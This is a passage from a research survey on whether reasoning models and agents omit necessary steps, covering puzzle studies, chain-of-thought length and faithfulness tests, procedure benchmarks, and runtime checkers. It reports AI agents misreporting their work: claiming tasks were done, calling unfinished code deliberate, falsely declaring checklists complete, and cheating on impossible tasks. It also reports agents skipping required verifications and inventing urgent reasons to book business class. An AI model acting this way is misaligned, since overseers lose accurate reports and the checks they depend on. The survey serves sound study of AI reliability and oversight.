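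They also tested whether the models used the lookahead they had written when choosing a move. Suppose a player considers two moves. Move A looks worth 5, but the opponent's best reply lowers its value to −3. Move B looks worth 2, and the best reply lowers its value to 1. A player who uses the whole tree of moves and replies chooses B, because 1 is better than −3. A myopic player compares 5 with 2 and chooses A, even if it has written out the reply that leads to −3.

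For every model in this part of the analysis, the myopic rule predicted the chosen moves better than the rule that used the whole tree. Only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns where only the whole-tree rule was right. In the earlier research on people, the rule with deeper search predicted moves better. The researchers also removed selected paragraphs from the models' reasoning and found that the final move depended mostly on the passages about immediate moves.

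This is a different problem from short lookahead. More thinking time might help a solver that cannot tell a sacrifice pays off because it never considers the position afterwards, but it would do little for one that works out the consequences and then chooses by first appearances. One weakness of the comparison is that the whole-tree rule treats the replies in the trace as the opponent's best. If a model wrote down only a weak reply but suspected there was a better one, the rule would misjudge its reasons. The removal experiment does not depend on that assumption, so it is the stronger evidence. Four-in-a-row doesn't require a player to undo progress, so the result is relevant to detour problems only as evidence of a general habit of ignoring later consequences.

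### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started the best-known argument about models and puzzles. It tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi and a version of the river-crossing puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. The models at first used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but they used fewer as they approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of their token allowance left.

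The researchers took the shrinking effort as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning, but critics offered more ordinary explanations. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written with the help of Claude, pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. At about ten tokens a move, 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the pattern was clear. When asked for a program to print the moves, they wrote a correct one. Lawsen later described the comment as a joke that had got out of hand and admitted that it contained mistakes, but some of its objections are still valid.

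The most damaging objection concerned the river-crossing puzzles. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross safely. The Apple study included puzzles with this boat and six or more pairs, which have no solution, and marked models as failing them.

The objection about output length holds only for the largest towers. Eight discs need 255 moves, or roughly 2,500 tokens, which is well within the output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tower experiment and let models give their moves a few at a time. The models still failed at around eight discs. But models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

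That success is weaker evidence of an ability to handle detours than it sounds. With so many pairs, the boat has to hold at least four people, and then one routine solves a puzzle of any size: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is over. Each return trip undoes some progress, but the solver has to discover the pattern only once. The 11-move puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two has no such routine, and it requires a return trip in the middle that undoes an unusual amount of progress.

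Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that small puzzle in the Apple study but almost perfectly solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Neither the token limit nor an impossible puzzle can explain the difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few river crossings of this kind in training, whereas solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common. The need for a return trip could also explain the failure. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not compare equally unfamiliar puzzles with and without a move away from the goal.

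The replications showed that the failures on the largest river puzzles were an artefact, while those on medium-sized towers were real for the models tested. They did not establish why effort fell. Token counts cannot show whether a model stopped early because it recognised that the list of moves would be hopelessly long, which is sensible, or left out necessary steps on a puzzle it could have solved.

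### Separating the detour from the tracking

The models' failures on the tower puzzle mostly reflect difficulty keeping track of a long series of moves, rather than a failure to take detours. In one experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure into the prompt, so that a model had only to follow it. The procedure specifies every move, including those that take a disc off its final peg, but the models still failed at about the same number of discs as before. A model that has the right instructions and still goes wrong after many moves has lost track of the discs' positions or misapplied a step.

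Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues also removed the need for the model to track the position. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they split a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi into single moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, included the current position and the rule for choosing the next move, and the system chose each move by a vote across several calls. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Many of those moves undo earlier progress, and the model had no difficulty making them when it was given the rule.

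The 8-puzzle experiment with the list of legal moves also supplied the position, but no rule, and the models solved nothing. Together, the results suggest that models of 2025 could carry out a move away from the goal but had trouble finding one themselves. The puzzles and models differ too much to establish this, and voting also removed errors that would have remained with a single call. A cleaner experiment would use one unfamiliar puzzle and supply the position, the rule, both or neither. It would also need current models, since the newest ones in these puzzle studies date from 2025. Half of the boards should be solvable without any move that increases the distance to the goal, and the other half should require one. If a model given an accurate board at every step still fails mainly on the boards that require such a move, poor tracking cannot be the reason.

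## Whether models prefer short reasoning and use the steps they write

The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* wrote less as puzzles approached the size at which they failed, which could reflect a general preference for short reasoning. That preference wouldn't show that models omit necessary steps, because a short chain of thought may contain everything the task needs. Models may also write steps that have no effect on the answer, so whether they tend towards short chains is a separate question from whether they use the steps they write.

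### The best length for a chain of thought

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, looked for the number of steps at which a model is most accurate. They gave four sizes of Qwen2.5 model the same 30 hard competition problems and collected 60 solutions per problem, varying the length as much as they could. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) was most accurate with 14 steps, and the largest (72 billion) with four. The largest model's longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than its solutions of the best length.

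Their explanation is a trade-off. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but creates more opportunities for error. In simplified form, the accuracy of a solution with N steps is proportional to

[(1 − s)(1 − d/N)]ᴺ

where s is the probability of choosing the wrong sub-problem at any step, and d is the difficulty of the whole problem divided by the model's capability, so that d/N is the probability of getting a sub-problem wrong. With s = 0.02 and d = 1, the value peaks at about 0.30 with six steps, while two steps or twenty give only 0.24. For a model twice as capable, d is 0.5 and the peak moves to three steps.

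In this formula, an extra step can divide up the work or introduce an error, but it can't correct an earlier error. The researchers treat checking and backtracking as just another way to split up a problem. The formula therefore explains why a strong model can take larger steps, but it doesn't imply that the model can skip checks.

*Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) used tasks with countable steps. To find out whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s, for example, a solver that reads one digit at a time has to update its running result five times. Accuracy again peaked at a certain reasoning length. That length rose with the number of updates (an average correlation of 0.80 across 11 models) but was only weakly correlated with the number of different states the solver had to tell apart (0.23). The best length thus seems to depend on how many operations have to happen one after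 another, which is close to what makes a step necessary.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) presents a theory that rests on different assumptions but also predicts that more capable models need shorter chains. Its experiments showed no clear best length on the hardest problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, though longer reasoning could still lower accuracy.

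### Does training shorten reasoning?

If better models need fewer steps, training that rewards only correct answers might shorten their reasoning without any length penalty. Wu and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to do 24 additions using between five and 24 written steps. It was right 96% of the time with five steps and 68% with 24, and after training that rewarded only correct answers, it came to favour five. But five was also the shortest length they report, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network moved towards the most accurate length or just the shortest.

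Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, found that during reinforcement learning, reasoning chains converged to longer lengths for harder tasks and, within each model family, to shorter lengths for larger models. Five training algorithms led to similar lengths. The researchers treat the length reached by training as optimal, which assumes that training finds the optimum.

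Training can also lengthen reasoning. DeepSeek's developers found that their model's chains grew longer during reinforcement learning while its results on complex tasks improved. Outcome rewards may shorten chains that are longer than the task requires and lengthen those that are too short. If so, they would favour whatever length works, and models would learn to skip necessary steps only where doing so doesn't lower the reward.

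### Picking the shortest of several attempts

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times. They compared the answer that followed the shortest reasoning chain with the answers that followed a random chain and the longest chain. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of 30 competition mathematics problems.

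| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest chain did worst in every case. The shortest chain beat a random one less consistently. On AIME 2025, for example, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest chains and 72.3% with random ones, though that is a difference of fewer than two problems out of 30.

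These comparisons are between attempts at the same question. Harder questions still took more reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged about 5,300 tokens on the third of problems it found easiest and 15,700 on the third it found hardest. A rule that favoured short chains on every question would therefore do the most harm on hard ones.

The result also doesn't show that removing steps from a long chain is harmless. Suppose a model finds a good approach in half its attempts and finishes in 4,000 tokens. In the other half, it starts with a bad approach and needs 10,000 tokens to recover, if it recovers at all. The short attempts will be right more often, but cutting the long ones off at 4,000 tokens would stop the model before it could recover. Hassid and colleagues found signs of this in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose incorrect chains contained an average of 352 words and phrases such as "wait"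 and "however", compared with 95 in correct chains. They took these words and phrases to indicate backtracking. The backtracking may be a response to an error, in which case suppressing it would make things worse.

When researchers cut chains short, accuracy falls. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped every chain at a fixed fraction of its length, and accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 80% to as low as 57%. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) gives an example of one question asked with many prompts, each requesting a different style of reasoning. With two exceptions, responses longer than a certain number of tokens reached the right answer and shorter ones did not.

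Hassid and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems, using either the shortest of ten solutions to each problem or a random one. The model averaged 57.9% on the mathematics competitions when trained on the shortest solutions and 56.3% when trained on random ones, and it used 5.8% fewer tokens with the shortest. But another model had written these short solutions in full, and no steps had been removed from them.

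### Carrying on after the answer

Researchers say a model is overthinking when it reasons for longer than a problem requires. The models that Kang and colleagues studied kept writing well past their first answer, with little gain in accuracy. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models often lengthened their reasoning appropriately when an easy question became slightly harder, but did not judge difficulty consistently. After fine-tuning that favoured shorter responses, even the correct responses were 10% to 25% shorter, so some of the original text was probably unnecessary.

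A model with a general preference for short reasoning would stop once it had an answer, but these models kept writing. Such a preference is therefore a poor explanation for failures like the car-wash answer in models that otherwise write thousands of unneeded tokens. The same model may overthink one problem and miss a necessary step in the next. This evidence doesn't refute the prediction that models under pressure to be brief drop final checks first, because these models were under no such pressure when they wrote the extra text.

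### Deleting one step at a time

The simplest test of whether a written step matters is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty did this with 16 models on up to six tasks in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (March 2026). They asked each model to reason step by step, then showed it its own response with one sentence removed. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of 486 medical questions correctly, and removing a step changed its answer only 1.7% of the time.

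One of their examples is a patient whose kidneys fail two weeks after a heart procedure. The third step of the reasoning notes a high count of one type of white blood cell, and the eleventh names the diagnosis. Deleting the third step leaves the eleventh, which the model wrote while the third was still in its context. The test therefore can't show what the model would have concluded without ever considering the blood count. Their published prompt template also repeats the question, so a model can work out the answer again from the beginning.

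Redundancy is another reason for caution, because if two lines of evidence each point to the same diagnosis, removing either leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with k independent routes to an answer should change it after at most 1/k of deletions. GPT-5.4 changed its answer after 0.1% of deletions when judging whether reviews were positive or negative, which they say would imply an absurd 1,000 routes or more. But their bound implies at most 1,000 routes. Two complete routes would be enough to explain the result, because no single deletion can block both.

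Experiments with artificial reviews suggest that redundancy matters. Deletions changed Claude's answer 3% of the time when a review had a single clear cue, and 35% of the time when the cues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story and condemns the acting.

A low score also doesn't mean that the reasoning as a whole was useless. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of a set of school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The model needed the reasoning, but evidently it could usually recover when one step was missing.

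OpenAI's o4-mini seemed to be the opposite case, changing its answer after 74% to 88% of deletions on five of the six tasks. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to its training by reinforcement learning. But when they showed the model just one step of its reasoning about a review, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have matched about half the time. Many of the replies were probably blank or unreadable to the scoring program, and such replies would count as changed answers in the deletion test too. Scoring had already caused one large error in the study. Correcting the program that read Claude's answers on a news-sorting task reduced Claude's score on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

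Other work supports the weaker claim that many written steps are unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. In that study, 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on their answers.

### Forcing an early answer

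Researchers can also make a model answer partway through its reasoning, rather than deleting a step from the middle. In June 2026, Scalena and colleagues did this after every sentence of the reasoning that three open models wrote for mathematics, logic and science questions. They recorded each answer and the probability the model gave it.

The probability usually rose abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest jump at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call that sentence the commitment boundary. Models sometimes held a different answer with some confidence before the boundary and later dropped it, so the early reasoning helped determine the answer. The answer hardly changed after the boundary, even though the models often wrote as if they were still in doubt. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its tokens,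 and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

To test whether the later text mattered, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems and forced an answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the model could still rely on its intact early reasoning when the later numbers were altered, but had no other reasoning to rely on when the early numbers were altered. Altering half of the later numbers also changed 28% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the later steps have little to no influence.

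Researchers can't use forced answers to tell a genuine recheck from an empty phrase about double-checking, because a check that passes leaves the answer unchanged. Their method would also usually place the boundary after any late check that found an error and changed the answer. The text after the boundary is therefore almost entirely reasoning that confirmed the answer, and its lack of effect in these chains is weak evidence about how useful checking is in general.

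Early commitment can also be sound, since a model that has worked through a problem and settled on the right answer by the halfway point has omitted nothing. *Drop the Act* (2026) separates three easily confused properties: whether a model stops writing once its answer is recoverable, whether its written steps logically support the answer, and whether those steps caused it. For example, a model may write a valid proof and then restate it at length, or stop promptly after a short, invalid argument.

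Prompting a model for an answer may push it to commit earlier than it otherwise would. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem by checking whether a correct answer stays correct at every later stopping point, not just whether the model can produce it once. Scalena and colleagues also excluded questions that the models could answer without reasoning, and they did not test agents. They warn that the later text might still affect the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions.

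Stopping near the boundary saved tokens but reduced accuracy somewhat. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise from a model's internal state when the model had settled on an answer. On competition mathematics, stopping after five consecutive signals from the classifier preserved 98% of the full accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On logic puzzles, a version of this method reduced accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens. Some of that loss came from stopping too soon, which is a risk with any rule that assumes later reasoning is unnecessary.

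### Written steps that a model learns to ignore

A model can also learn to write a step and then take no notice of it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced this behaviour in February 2026 in small networks that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each example had a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, such as

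2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because the numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do on a clock. In some training examples, the researchers replaced a number in the problem or the intermediate step with a random one, but kept the original answer.

They then changed the intermediate step that a trained network had written and checked whether its answer changed too. A network that reasons stepwise uses the altered step, while one that has switched to what they call skip-step reasoning ignores it and gives the answer to the original problem. The networks reasoned stepwise when few of the intermediate steps in training were wrong, but switched sharply to skip-step reasoning once the share of wrong steps passed a certain level.

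The change makes sense because it lets the network predict the answer more accurately. If 10% of the steps in training are wrong but only 1% of the problems are, a network that relies on the step will be right about 90% of the time, and one that works directly from the problem about 99%. Working from the problem is harder because the network has to do two operations at once. When the researchers made the problems longer, so that bypassing the step took even more work, the networks kept using the step at higher noise levels.

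With those noise levels, a single network relied on the written step at first. As training continued, its predictions became highly uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed, which suggests that it had learned to detect the inconsistency. Eventually it ignored the step. Wang and colleagues infer that prolonged fine-tuning on worked solutions could make larger models' reasoning less faithful too. That is a large extrapolation from three-layer networks and one kind of sum, and they did not study reinforcement learning. But the experiment does show that a network can stop using a written step because its training text is unreliable, even without any reward for brevity.

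A network that ignores a written step in this way still has to work out the answer from the problem, so this does not count as omitting a step.

### Looking for steps that are not there

Deleting steps and forcing answers can only test steps that a model has written, not those it omitted. If a written step seems to have no effect in these tests, it may have been unnecessary, or the model may have done the same work internally, and neither case is an omission. The wording of the chain is a poor guide to which happened. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace readable reasoning, so a model can apparently use the extra tokens even when the text is meaningless.

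The reverse case, in which a model writes that it has verified a result but has not, is more worrying for safety. To detect this, researchers could plant an error in a model's reasoning and let it continue freely. Existing experiments have not done this. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers but demanded an answer at once, so the model had no chance to notice the change in further written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty planted arithmetic errors and asked models whether the reasoning was correct, which tests whether a model can check reasoning on request. A model that found such errors when asked but otherwise continued past them would be omitting a check it could perform.

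The ambiguity is smaller when a check requires a tool, because a log of the model's actions will show whether it used the tool.

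## Agents that leave out required checks

A check can be missing from an agent's log of tool calls for several reasons. Suppose a bank's procedure for new business customers is to search a sanctions list, reject the customer at once if there is a match, and otherwise check the company register. An agent that rejects a sanctioned company without opening the register was right to stop early. If an agent tries to use the register but can't, it lacks an ability, and telling it to be more thorough won't help. A missing check is evidence that an agent prefers to skip checks only if the agent needed to use the register, could have done so, and approved the customer without it.

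### Correct answers that bypass the procedure

Schabert and Peters looked for omissions using SOP-Bench, a benchmark of standard operating procedures. These are the written instructions companies give staff for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods. Four models that anyone can download carried out tasks from 13 procedures, in 15,475 trials. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server gave the model the same procedure one step at a time, releasing the next step only after the model had reported the result of the current one.

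They count an answer as grounded if coverage, the share of expected tools that the model called, is at least half. Coverage doesn't depend on the inputs the model gives each tool, so an agent that verifies the wrong company can still pass.

The main results pool 12 of the procedures. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, ungrounded correct answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of each model's trials. A single "know your business" procedure, for verifying business customers, accounted for roughly four-fifths of these answers for Kimi K2.5 and three-fifths for DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives the counts for that procedure's 90 tasks.

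| Model | Correct, whole procedure in prompt | Of these, ungrounded | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

Schabert and Peters describe the ungrounded answers in the first condition (31% to 49%) as reached without a single prescribed verification tool, but their measure establishes only that the model called fewer than half of the prescribed tools. In some cases, the model may also have been justified in stopping early, because the expected tools depend on the case only in three procedures with branches, and this procedure is apparently not one of them. Inability is a less likely explanation, at least for the three larger models, because they readily called the tools when the server led them through the steps.

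An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden the problem, because the models often produced the answer the benchmark expected without doing the verification. All four models gave fewer correct answers when they went through the steps, and DeepSeek's total fell by more than half.

A fault in another procedure, for inspecting warehouse packages, made skipping the check look even better. The barcode validation tool contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 57% when it had the whole procedure and took the barcode result from the case data, but only 45% when it went step by step and used the tool. The researchers noticed the fault because they had a record of each step, and they left this procedure out of the main study.

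More explicit instructions may have encouraged shortcuts. In a preliminary study, DeepSeek answered 60.8% of tasks correctly with the original procedures, and only 0.3% of its correct answers were ungrounded. The researchers then rewrote the procedures to name the tool for each step, state the thresholds for each decision and mark requirements with words such as "MUST". Accuracy rose to 82.6%, but the ungrounded share of correct answers rose to 5.1%. The researchers attribute this to the explicit rules letting the model infer an answer without calling the tools. That would fit the prediction that models omit more steps when the answer is nearer, although the rewrite changed several things at once.

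### One step at a time

Across the pooled procedures, step-by-step delivery cut ungrounded correct answers to between 0.2% and 0.3% of trials. Part of this reduction follows from the design. The server withholds later steps until the model has reported on the earlier ones, so the model has little opportunity to jump to the answer.

With step-by-step delivery, the share of trials in which the model called at least half of the expected tools also rose for every model, from 76% to 95% for Ministral and from 95% to 99% for Kimi. But when the researchers required every expected tool, the share fell for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They could not tell which result was right, because SOP-Bench does not list the tools that each task needs. Step-by-step delivery looked worse when they inferred the list from correct runs with the full prompt, but the full prompt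 looked worse by a similar margin when they inferred it from correct step-by-step runs.

Ministral, the smallest model, probably had a different problem from the others. On some procedures it abandoned the instructions in most trials when it had to work from the full text, but it usually made the calls when given one instruction at a time. The tools and data were the same in both conditions, so many of its omissions look like difficulty following a long document, which is closer to inability than to a preference for shortcuts. With one instruction at a time, its grounded accuracy rose from 61.0% to 67.5%, but about two-thirds of that gain came from replacing ungrounded correct answers with grounded ones. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points of overall accuracy.

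Hiding the later steps also prevents a model from looking ahead. Grounded accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points on a procedure for classifying videos and 14.0 points on one for detecting referral abuse. Both procedures are decision trees, where knowing the later steps can help. Showing one step at a time may therefore work better for a fixed checklist than for a task whose steps depend on one another.

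### Calls in the wrong order

A benchmark can avoid disputes about which tool calls a task needs by generating each task from a known solution. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) did this with 12 artificial procedures, whose instructions included loops, branches and lists to process item by item. The tools performed fixed arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", which gave the models no clue to their function. A program checked the log of each run against rules written in a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

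The table shows how often seven models followed three kinds of rule without intervention, and their final accuracy. The branch rules require a model to take the prescribed branch and not the other.

| Model | Branches | Number of calls | Whole sequence in order | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.8% | 98.3% | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.6% | 95.0% | 15.3% | 94.4% |
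| Kimi-K2.6 | 98.6% | 93.2% | 45.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2% | 86.4% | 11.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 94.3% | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86.2% | 88.9% | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.9% | 87.2% | 11.1% | 32.5% |

The models broke rules on the order of calls far more often than rules on the number of calls. They broke between 2% and 14% of the rules on number, and some of those violations were extra calls rather than missing ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always reached the right answer but rarely followed the prescribed sequence.

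Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many of these violations came from models sending several calls at once when the procedure listed them one after another. This is harmless if the calls are independent, but it matters a great deal if one call checks another, because a check has to come before the solver relies on the result. An agent that pays an invoice and then verifies the supplier has omitted the check, even though its log contains every required call. A measure based only on tool names, such as coverage, would miss this.

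The same researchers also asked three models where 160 functions and classes were defined in public Python projects. The models could list directories and read files, and the researchers told them to read the source code and not rely on memory. Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B each answered about half the questions correctly, but each correct answer cited at least one name that didn't come from a file the model had read. Across the three models, accuracy was 52% on popular projects and 24% on obscure ones. This suggests that the models often recalled the answer from training, though the projects also differed in size and complexity.

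The test is strict, because a file name in a directory listing did not count as evidence, and a sensible programmer might sometimes guess a location from the listing. But such guesses can be wrong. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, looked for a function in the plotting library matplotlib by listing three directories, then named a plausible file in the main package without opening any files. The function was in a different folder, which the model had never looked at.

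### Checkers that intervene during a run

Several research groups have built programs that read an agent's log as it works and step in when the agent departs from the procedure. The one in *AgentLTL* examines each call before it runs. It blocks any call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but if the agent immediately repeats the same call unchanged, the program lets it through.

This raised the average compliance score for five of the seven models. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy rose the most, from 50.8% to 91.1%. Elkoussy and Perez report a mean accuracy gain of 1.9 percentage points, but by their figures, accuracy fell for five models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 71.1% even though its compliance improved. The models repeated a blocked call after only about 1% of the warnings about order, but changing course evidently did not ensure that they could finish the task.

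Blocking individual calls also does little about checks that never happen. A program can block a payment that comes before its check, but it can't flag a check as missing while the run continues, because the agent might still make it. The program should look for missing steps when the agent tries to finish, which is also when people make post-completion errors.

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that stops an agent from finishing before it has met all its obligations. A language model first translates a written manual into formal rules, which a program then applies to every task. In one example, a travel manual requires an agent to check the distance before it books anything, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for urgent trips with no economy seat available. Without supervision, agents often invented an urgent reason or never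 made a booking. The program blocks a booking made before the distance check and tells the agent to do the check first. If the agent tries to stop after the check, the program prompts it to book the trip.

The researchers ran each task five times and estimated how often all five runs would succeed. For GPT-5.4 mini, this figure rose from 62% to 77% on one set of tasks and from 34% to 61% on a set about airline customers. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on the airline tasks but from 23% to 26% on a retail set, a difference within the margin of error. Llama 3.1, an older open model, improved most, from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks and from 0% to 76% on banking tasks, so it could evidently make the necessary calls once it was told which came next.

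Three rival systems helped less, often because they blocked calls without providing an alternative, and the agents repeated the same calls. But Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the manual's translation is not guaranteed to be correct. If it omits a required check, the checker will not stop the agent from skipping that check.

Neither study was designed to show that an agent could have done the task unaided. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it kept only the 15 skills (written guides to a type of task) that all four agent-model combinations had completed successfully at least once in five attempts. One skill compares trends in consumption and investment, using economic data recorded at different intervals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had completed this task before, but on some later attempts it skipped the step that puts the data on the same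 time scale. The checker blocked the next step and identified the missing one, which the agent then completed.

Average success across the 15 skills rose from 62.6% to 77.7% with the full system. Most of this gain came from the system's advice on how to do each step, drawn from earlier successes and failures, rather than from catching skipped steps. When the researchers removed that advice and kept the rest, success averaged about 65%. When they put all the guidance in the prompt at the start, it averaged about 73%. Doing a step badly was probably a bigger problem on these tasks than leaving it out. In another run of the economics task, for example, the agent applied the right statistical filter but used a setting meant for annual data on quarterly data.

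Inability could still explain some of the results, because Lu and colleagues selected the skills using the original version of each task and then tested the agents on new versions, some of which may have been harder. On one skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 12% of the time without help.

### Stopping early and admitting it

Formal checkers need a list of required steps, and much of the work that people give to agents comes without one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described his experience of such work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large or loosely specified projects, often leaving them unsupervised. Opus 4.5 regularly stopped before doing everything he had asked and reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, where failure was more likely and a program could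 not easily test the result.

In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to asynchronous operation, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not add the interruptions he had asked for or test anything. The existing tests passed, but only because the code they exercised had not changed. In its report, the model described the leftover functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

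Greenblatt found that a model that had reported success would usually admit, as soon as he asked, that it had not followed all the instructions. The models therefore probably didn't skip steps because they were unaware of the instructions, and the admissions support the prediction that models can name the steps they omit. This support is limited because the question suggests that something is missing. He also mentions a model that kept asking where the problem was after he told it to look for issues when there were none.

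He tried several remedies. An exit checklist and a second agent that reviewed the work both helped somewhat. But when the reviewer pointed out unfinished work, the first agent would sometimes say it lacked time, although it had no deadline. He then required the agent to declare in writing that it had gone through the entire checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes declared this without having done it. A checker that relies on an agent's declaration is weaker than one that reads the log. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist created the opposite problem, as the model spent too long on unproductive checks.

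These are one researcher's impressions, and he didn't count how often each failure occurred. Greenblatt said that his work was unusual and probably made the failures more common, and that he couldn't always tell a lack of ability from a lack of effort. He thought Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, mainly because it could handle more text before it became prone to stopping early. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparably demanding work, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. He was more confident of improvement in early stopping than in exaggerated reports, and thought similar failures were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts struggle to judge the result.

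Developers' own accounts are more favourable. Greenblatt quotes the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic describes it as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". He had not used that model, but he had found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved worse than their system cards led him to expect. He notes that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. He had only second-hand reports about OpenAI's models, which suggested that the company's coding agent, Codex, was less sloppy and exaggerated less, but was also less competent on loosely specified work.

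Both accounts could be accurate. A developer that repeats the same tests will see fewer failures as its models improve, whereas a user who gives each new model the hardest work it can manage may see little change. Deciding between the accounts would require counting skipped steps on tasks that become harder as models improve.

### Checks that belong to no one

Agents that work in teams can also omit a check because none of them treats it as its job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may fail to help in an emergency. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

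The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore could not meet both requirements and had to choose between safety and cost.

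Teams generally built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. To look for the cause, the researchers had another model read the logs and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real patient records, whether any had seen harmful results, and whether any had then tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these.

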